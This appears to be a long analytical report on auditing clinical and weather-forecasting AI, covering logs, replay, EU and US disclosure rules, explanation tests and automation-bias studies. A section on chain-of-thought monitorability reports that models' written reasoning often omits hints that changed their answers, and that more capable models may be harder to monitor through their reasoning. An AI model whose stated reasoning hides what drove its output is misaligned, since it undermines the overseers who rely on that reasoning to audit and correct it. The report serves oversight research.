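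A chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software or a person wrote it. If a colleague read the alert under nurse N-207's login, the chain preserves the wrong name. It also can't prove that the record is complete, because if the software never wrote an entry, the next one links to whatever came before. Auditors can catch some gaps by counting entries, since a model that runs every 15 minutes should leave four an hour, and by comparing the record with the logs from the hospital's laboratory and login systems.

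### Running the case again, and why it may fail

An investigator can use the stored input, version and settings to run the case through the same system again. This should be easy for the sepsis alert. If model 2.3 returns 41 again, the record is probably sound. The investigator can then replace the filled-in lactate of 1.4 with 4.0 to see how much the missing test mattered.

Language models are much harder to replay. They compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally pick one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Noori and colleagues measured this variation at the University of California San Diego, where a language model extracts facts from patients' records for a report on sepsis care by answering up to 17 questions per patient. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the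 time on average, and in 83.6% of cases every run agreed. Agreement was 100% on whether a patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether there was an infection.

These were short answers to fixed questions, and full paragraphs would surely vary more. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Replay is still useful when the answers vary, because an investigator could run the prompt 100 times and count the errors. If 90 of the drafts omit the follow-up appointment, the fault probably lies in the prompt or the model, and other patients are at risk. If two omit it, the original omission may have been a rare failure. Neither result shows what the doctor saw, so the record has to contain the original output.

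Even if developers switch off the random choice by always taking the most probable next piece of text, the output may still differ from run to run. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A busy server processes many users' requests together and may group its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable words is chosen, and everything after that word may change too.

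The system may also have changed. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may patch or retrain a model after deployment. If the product name stays the same, the hospital may never know. A clinic can check for changes by recording the exact version number, where the supplier gives one, and by sending a fixed set of test questions every week to see whether the answers shift. If the supplier withdraws a model that ran only on its own servers, the clinic can no longer replay the model's advice, unless the contract obliges the supplier to keep a working copy. A hospital or weather service that holds the model's files itself can store them, along with the software needed to run them.

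The input can also be lost. The Bern log sensibly saved space by storing pointers to cells in the hospital's database instead of copying the values. But if a laboratory later corrects a result, an investigator who follows the pointer may find a number that the model never received, so the database has to keep its old values too.

### Model cards, technical files and the EU's logging duties

To find out whether anyone tested the sepsis model on patients who had just had surgery, an investigator needs documents about the system, because a log of single outputs doesn't record that. A model card describes a model's design, intended use, test results and known limits, and a data sheet does the same for a dataset. These documents describe the system at one moment, usually its release, and contain nothing about what happened on the evening of 17 November. The version number in the audit record links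 an output to the right model card, if the developer issues a new card with each version.

Many developers write these documents badly or not at all. Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry often see documenting data and development as slow, optional and unnecessary, partly because developers work on several projects at once.

The EU's AI Act will require both kinds of evidence for high-risk systems once those duties begin, which is August 2028 for medical devices. Under Article 11, the developer must write a technical file before selling the system, including its design, training data and testing. Smaller companies may use a simplified file, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that this option now extends to firms with fewer than 750 employees that are also below a limit on turnover or assets. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log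 events automatically throughout its life. The Act specifies what the log must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, so a sepsis alarm could probably comply without recording what the doctor saw or why the doctor dismissed the alarm.

The developer must keep the technical file for ten years, but developers and deployers have to keep the logs under their control for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. Six months is very short for medicine. Doctors in Germany, for example, must keep patients' records for ten years after treatment ends. An injured patient there generally has three years to sue, counted from the end of the year in which they learn of the injury and who caused it, with an outer limit of 30 years. In the Swedish breast screening trial, researchers counted cancers that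 surfaced up to two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could still have a woman's scan, the radiologist's report and the technical file, but no record of the risk score used to assign her scan to one reader instead of two.

The Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a court or regulator could well decide that six months is too short for a hospital. The safer course is to keep the core fields for as long as the medical record they belong to.

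### The end of the American disclosure rule

A US rule about documents of this kind is about to lapse. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but healthcare providers need certified software to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them by type: who built and funded the tool, whom it was meant for, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed in validation, and how it would be maintained and monitored.

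On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule that removes this duty and a duty on developers to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

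ONC is probably right that clinicians don't read about training data while treating a patient. But most of the public comments on this point opposed the removal, and some said the real readers are the people in a hospital who choose, buy and oversee software. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. I find the commenters more convincing, because low use at the bedside is weak evidence of whether a purchasing committee needed the information. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings doesn't settle the question, because it covers the whole rule, which also drops 14 other certification requirements.

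Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, and a large hospital group may well get them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is also among the least able to afford its own testing of the tool. It probably won't get a discount either, since The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will spend their savings on new technology. ONC has left open whether its next rule will return to AI oversight. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) predicts a proposal, perhaps before the end of the year.

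The old rule never required hospitals to log individual alerts, so removing it takes nothing out of a hospital's own log. Without the rule, though, the log's model field may identify a version the hospital knows almost nothing about.

### Cost, privacy and the fear of being watched

Audit records pile up quickly. BEACON produced 223,840 of them from 212 patients in under four months, more than 1,000 per patient. In New York, a model that predicts missed appointments produced 2.9 million in eight months. At two kilobytes each, 2.9 million records would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, so storage is not the main problem with short records like these. Scans and the full working of a language model take far more space, but staff time to connect the systems and read the results probably costs more than storing either.

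Noori and colleagues suggest saving space by keeping detailed traces only for a random sample, for high-risk cases, or for a while after an update. This works for monitoring a system's general performance but works badly for complaints, because the case that ends in court will usually be outside the sample, and a patient whom the software wrongly scored as low-risk will not trigger extra logging. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by keeping the basic fields for every output and sampling only the bulky ones.

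Privacy is a reason to keep less. A log of prompts contains diagnoses, names and whatever else doctors type. The tool by Ojewale and colleagues stores fingerprints of prompts and answers, and at most a short preview of the text. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy someone produces later is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it if no copy survives. For high-stakes advice, the hospital needs to keep the text itself, tightly restrict access to it and log who opens it. MedLog would keep its records apart from the legal medical record, so a patient who asks for their file might never learn that an AI score existed, although Noori and colleagues suggest including the records in the data that patients can download.

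Staff also have reason to worry, because a manager could easily use these records to rank them by how quickly they open alerts. The specimen, for example, names a nurse who took 38 minutes to open one. Such a ranking would be a poor measure of care. In the Vietnamese trial, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus, possibly because they could already see how ill those patients were. Staff who expect punishment will also learn to click on every alert immediately and type "clinically reviewed" as the reason, making the most useful field in the record uninformative.

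A hospital can limit in writing who may use the log and for what, and can forbid using response times to rank individuals, though a court may still order the log's disclosure. But the record can also protect staff. The doctor in the specimen dismissed a correct alarm, and the display field is the only evidence that the software had hidden the missing test.

Records of overruled outputs can also show how much human review changes decisions. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the figure to 84%. So the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. Nonalgorithmic treats these as reversals, which may be wrong if the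 software was only passing on cases it could not settle. Checking this would require the individual records, with the reason for each decision.

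## Whether an AI system's explanations can be audited

In the invented sepsis record, the doctor's screen listed the patient's pulse and temperature as the reasons for the high score. The doctor dismissed the alarm because both often rise after surgery, so the stated reasons affected the decision at least as much as the score did. An investigator can often check whether those reasons were true by changing an input and rerunning the case.

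### How software produces reasons, and how to test them

| What the expert sees | How the software makes it | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map, with coloured patches over a scan | It measures how much the score changes when each part of the image changes | Covering the brightest patch barely affects the score |
| List of influential inputs | It compares scores with and without each input | Changing the top input barely affects the score, or changing an unlisted one affects it a lot |
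| Cited source | A search finds passages, and the model writes its answer with them in the prompt | The passage does not support the claim, or the answer stays the same without it |
| Written chain of reasoning | The model generates steps as text before its answer | Something missing from the steps turns out to have changed the answer |

Covering part of a chest X-ray with a grey square can be a misleading test of a heat map. The altered image is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may drop because of the square itself. An auditor should also try filling the covered area with tissue from a healthy scan. Another check is to scramble the model's trained values and draw the map again. If the new map looks much like the old one, it probably follows the bright areas and edges of the picture, regardless of how the model uses them.

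Lists of inputs are easy to misread even when they are correct. Suppose a sepsis score is 10 for a patient with normal temperature and pulse, 20 with only a fever, 16 with only a fast pulse, and 40 with both. A common method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Fever adds 10 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its share is 17. The fast pulse adds 6 or 20, so its share is 13. The shares correctly add up to the 30-point increase. But if an investigator replaces the fever with a normal temperature, the score falls by 24 points, not 17. The list doesn't show that the two signs together raise the score by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

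ECMWF in effect tested an explanation of this kind when it cut the weight on soil moisture and its false rain stopped.

### Explaining an output and justifying reliance on it

A cited source can fail the removal test and still be useful. If the guideline does recommend the drug, the doctor has a good reason to prescribe it, even if the model would have suggested it without the guideline.

An explanation of an output describes why the system produced it, while a justification gives a good reason to rely on it. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that technical methods provide only explanations. A model gives an input a large weight because that improved its results in training, so anyone who wants to know whether the weight is appropriate has to ask the people who chose the data and the training goal. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical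 AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) gives the example of software that rates a woman's breast scan as high-risk and highlights the features that most affected the rating. Even if the features look relevant, a physician who disagrees has little reason to change their mind.

"Pulse and temperature raised the score" is therefore an explanation, while "this version did well in a silent test on our own patients" is a justification. A true explanation can also be a reason to distrust a system. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. The link held in the training data, but the predictions could go wrong in a hospital with different visiting habits.

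That discovery concerned the model as a whole, which a hospital needs to understand before buying it. An investigator usually needs an explanation of one output after the event. McDermid and colleagues call these global and local explanations, and a hospital that has only one kind may be unable to answer questions that require the other.

### Whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

The FDA's condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation assumes that they will notice when the basis is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study that JAMA published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians in 13 US states each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive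 pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction.

Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One of these, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%, and it changed as follows:

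| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers intended the heat maps to make the models' bias obvious. The maps highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet showing them to clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not a significant improvement. The maps accurately showed what the models relied on and would have passed the tests in the table above, but the clinicians didn't conclude from them that the model was wrong. The study was a web survey, and doctors with a real patient might look more closely, although they would also have less time.

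Later studies of heat maps are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could easily be due to chance. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but a doctor misled by a heat map might well rate it just as highly.

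Explanations in words might be easier to check against medical knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now several generations old, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis.

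Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. They followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning (28 of 92 judgments) and 28% of the time with a single diagnosis (34 of 120). So the reasoning didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting bad advice than a single diagnosis with almost no explanation did, though it seems to have made them somewhat more willing to accept good advice.

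GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One extra correct answer could raise a group's average by up to 5 points. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they included only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

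Some explanations help people catch an AI system's errors. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites a few experiments in which participants accepted fewer errors when researchers tailored the explanations to make the answers easier to check. In a separate experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who had seen only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Explanations seemed to reduce this risk. An explanation probably helps when checking it takes less work than solving the problem again. A guideline passage beside the patient's potassium result meets that standard, but a coloured patch on a lung image often doesn't.

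A hospital can also test whether its doctors use the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the listed reasons for an insulin dose so that they made no sense, then showed them to clinicians without warning. If doctors accept doses just as readily when the reasons are nonsense, the genuine reasons aren't helping them check the doses. This test should be run in a simulation, not during the care of real patients.

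### Whether written reasoning reveals what changed the answer

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be sensible and still leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the answer switched to the hinted option, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

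Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but a hospital can easily repeat the method. It could take a patient's notes, add a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis, and check whether the model's answer changes and whether the letter appears in its reasoning or only the symptoms do.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built a broader set of tests at OpenAI, including some that change the input in this way. The reasoning of leading models was generally but not perfectly informative, and it revealed more than the models' actions alone. Longer reasoning was usually more informative, but a doctor won't read several pages of it about a potassium prescription. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, software can monitor reasoning only if the text contains information about the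 output and the software can extract it.

Written reasoning may become less useful for auditing as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down, and how far it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems silently, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect measures, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming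 harder to oversee. A hospital that has tested a model's reasoning should therefore retest it after each update.

The hospital may not have the AI system's reasoning to test. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models gave users only a summary, and that some of Anthropic's newest models omitted the reasoning by default. If a summary in the audit record doesn't mention the referral letter, an investigator can't tell whether the letter was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to the reasoning and publish four measures of its quality and usefulness for monitoring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some but not all of these measures.

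Written reasoning can be useful to an investigator even when it is imperfect. In OpenAI's study of GPT-6 Astra, doubts in the written reasoning helped researchers find the runs in which the model did worse work. An investigator can similarly use a sentence in the reasoning to decide which input to change first.

### Whether an opaque system needs an explanation at all

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required explanations. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works. Because a less accurate system misses more illnesses, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", in a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote.

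London's argument works well for most weather forecasts. Hurricane forecasters gave weight to DeepMind's track forecasts because of their record that season, much as a doctor trusts lithium because of its results. The argument is weaker for record heat, where there may be no comparable past cases to judge a system by. The drug comparison also fits diagnosis less well, because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas Epic's sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds in different places. The argument therefore supports an opaque diagnostic system only if someone has tested that version on similar patients.

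Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people can be justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it. They think reliability requires more than a good test score. As Buijsman explains, a system that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail their standard even if it scored well, because experts know that faces are not a sound guide to crime. On this view, anyone can reasonably believe tomorrow's rain forecast if the model has a good record for that region and season. The record must be for that region because a good average over a continent can hide a local fault such as ECMWF's false rain. A doctor can likewise be justified in relying on a well-tested diagnostic system. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the patient's family will learn only that the software is usually right, which doesn't help them show what went wrong.

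The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions and wants models that people can understand from the start. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that understandable models are generally less accurate, and Buijsman reports that studies have found no clear trade-off. For a sepsis score based on a dozen measurements, a hospital can test a points chart against the opaque model on its own patients. If the chart does about as well, the hospital has little reason to buy the opaque model. Scans are harder because single pixels mean nothing to a radiologist. Weather forecasting has no points chart either, and the nearest equivalent is the physics-based model, whose equations meteorologists understand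 even though no one could follow the whole calculation.

Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter and argues that they support the case for explanations, because the final decision is what counts and people use opaque advice badly. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help, mostly because people stuck to their own first answers. People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it or correct the system behind it.

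Buijsman acknowledges that heat maps and lists of inputs have made little difference in most experiments. He replies that these methods never gave people real understanding, so the experiments don't show what a proper explanation would do. That may be true, but it leaves only a handful of studies as evidence that proper explanations improve decisions. The argument is weaker for weather, because a service can score its official forecasts and see directly whether forecasters do better with opaque guidance. It is stronger for diagnosis, because outcomes arrive late and the doctor has to answer to others in the meantime. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022), a study of breast screening and cancer team meetings, notes that clinicians will use an AI system's explanation as material for their own account of what they did. If the explanation is false, the doctor may repeat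 it in good faith to colleagues, and later to an inspector.

Buijsman proposes keeping the AI output further from the final decision. He describes a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, but doesn't predict whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests and can explain the diagnosis from their results. A forecaster could similarly use an AI ensemble to decide where to send an aircraft, then base the forecast partly on the aircraft's measurements. The doctor still needs to know when to order a test the software didn't suggest, because a diagnosis can be wrong even when the available results fully explain it.

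## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Most safeguards for AI advice depend on a person to stop a bad output before it does harm. This reviewer might be a doctor reading a sepsis score or a forecaster weighing a model's storm track. Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one.

### A filter with two error rates

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 4% of them, or 400, are wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 160. The same reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,600 sound outputs, which adds 192 errors. The total after review is 352, so the reviewer has caught 240 errors but reduced the total by only 48.

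To put this generally, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of sound outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of wrong outputs is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

c/f > (1 − p)/p.

When 4% of outputs are wrong, there are 24 sound outputs for every wrong one, so review reduces total errors only if the reviewer is more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong output as a sound one. The reviewer in the example is 30 times as likely, which is just enough. If a new version of the system gets only 1% wrong, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. In 10,000 outputs, the same reviewer would leave 40 of the 100 errors and add 198, for a total of 238. A hospital that upgrades its software while its reviewers work as before could end up with more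 errors than the software would have made alone.

This count treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In the 1% case the reviewer prevents 60 errors and causes 198, so review is still worthwhile if each prevented error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong override. That could easily be true when the choice is between missing sepsis and giving unnecessary antibiotics. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with the right answer, but a doctor might replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

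Reviewers catch fewer AI errors when they rely too much on the software, a tendency called automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to the way people divide their attention. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, also warns of the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the software's output and so override correct outputs more often.

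### Doctors who saw planted errors

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

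The experiment shows that even experts can defer to a machine they have just started using. It can't show how often they do so at work, where a product that got 30% of its suggestions wrong would soon lose their trust. Rarer errors might do less damage in total but be harder to spot, because readers stop expecting them.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, the share of scans called unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that false AI findings don't affect experts.

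Training in AI may not be enough for reviewers to catch its errors either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

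If the three correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where it would be about 28 points. Part of that gap reflects the benefit of the correct advice the comparison group received on those cases, and the rest reflects harm from the wrong advice. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it could not separate the two. The cases were also fictitious, and half of the recommendations given to the misled group were wrong, far more than a doctor should meet in practice.

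The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. They used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating by three language models from other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

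The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The errors were also easy for the light to flag, because researchers had written them and the other models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes on their own, and then a wrong recommendation would get a green light.

### Doctors who met the AI's own errors

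Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested doctors with an AI's unaltered answers, including its mistakes. The 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer with cited sources from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

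This is a good result if the AI is there to help the doctor. The published counts also allow the reverse calculation, with the doctor as a filter on the AI:

| Who answered | Wrong answers in 736 decisions |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 128 |
| AI alone | 92 |

The doctors corrected 31 (34%) of the AI's 92 wrong answers, but gave a wrong answer in 67 (10%) of the 644 cases where the AI was right. They were therefore about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong, that ratio had to exceed seven for the doctors to be more accurate than the AI alone. In most of the 67 cases, the doctors kept their own wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one.

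The doctors could not examine patients or order tests, which are a reviewer's usual advantages over the software, so dermatologists can probably catch more errors in a clinic than on exam questions.

The cited sources both helped and misled doctors. When doctors thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large, and it limits the case for placing a guideline passage beside each recommendation. The passage helps only if the doctor can tell whether it supports the answer or only appears to.

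*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which automation bias did much less harm. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). With AI, the pathologists correctly diagnosed 477 readings that they had got wrong without it. They got 32 wrong that they had got right without it, but only 12 of those errors clearly came from adopting the AI's mistake. Ignoring correct advice seems to have caused more errors, since the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in about 91% of readings and the AI's in about 98%. With only eight pathologists, though, a few stubborn or trusting ones could change these results.

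*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a less favourable result, also from pathology. In 560 assessments, experts estimated whether a measure of tumour cells was above or below 25%, then saw the AI's estimate. They switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those switches turned a right answer into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but when they happened, it made the experts' estimates less accurate. After filtering, the sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

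### People and AI together across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. They compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). It did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

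Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The dermatologists in the table above show the same pattern.

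The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It also sets a high bar, since a hospital often doesn't know in advance whether the human or the AI will do better on a given kind of case. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The pooled tasks differ so much that neither average predicts how a particular radiology department would perform.

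A more useful finding for design is that human-AI combinations did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this result is exploratory, because experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. The Swedish breast screening trial divided work between radiologists and AI in roughly this way, using an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each scan.

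### The official hurricane forecast against the models

Weather forecasters also review AI output, and everyone can see how well they do it. In the National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett, then science officer at the National Hurricane Center, said that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The centre's own report on 2025 allows a direct test. Cangialosi and colleagues scored the official forecast and the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble on identical sets of forecasts. The table shows average errors, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second:

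| | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Hogsett's claim was wrong for storm tracks in 2025. DeepMind's model had smaller errors than the official forecast at every lead time up to four days in the Atlantic, and from a day and a half onwards in the eastern Pacific. Its advantage in the Atlantic was 18% at three days, though the report describes it as slight. The official track forecast beat every other individual model in the comparison at every lead time in both oceans. That comparison left out ECMWF's AI model, which also had lower track errors than the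 official forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

The evidence supports the claim better for intensity. The official forecast and DeepMind's were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, and the official one was more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The report also found that official forecasts were more consistent from one cycle to the next than those of several established models, but it did not test DeepMind's for consistency.

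No official report on 2026 has appeared yet. Local 10 reported preliminary figures from James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, that showed DeepMind ahead by up to 30% on track at five days by early September and about even on intensity. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead on track in mid-October. The Atlantic evidence is thin because the season there produced only one hurricane, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026).

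That hurricane, Isaias, shows how much the forecasters' role has changed. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the centre's forecasters closely matched their forecast to DeepMind's model from the start, while physics-based models generally predicted a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane, as the centre had forecast. The physics-based ensembles had put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, so overriding the AI in their favour would have been a serious mistake. But in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the centre's director, Michael Brennan, told NPR that the centre predicted the storm's intensity better than DeepMind's model did.

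Official forecasts now draw on DeepMind's model, so comparing the two measures what forecasters gain or lose by departing from the model, not how well they forecast without it. They lose some accuracy when predicting a storm's track, partly because they choose to keep the forecast steady. In 2025, their departures from the model made intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific more accurate.

### Why forecasters may be better placed than doctors

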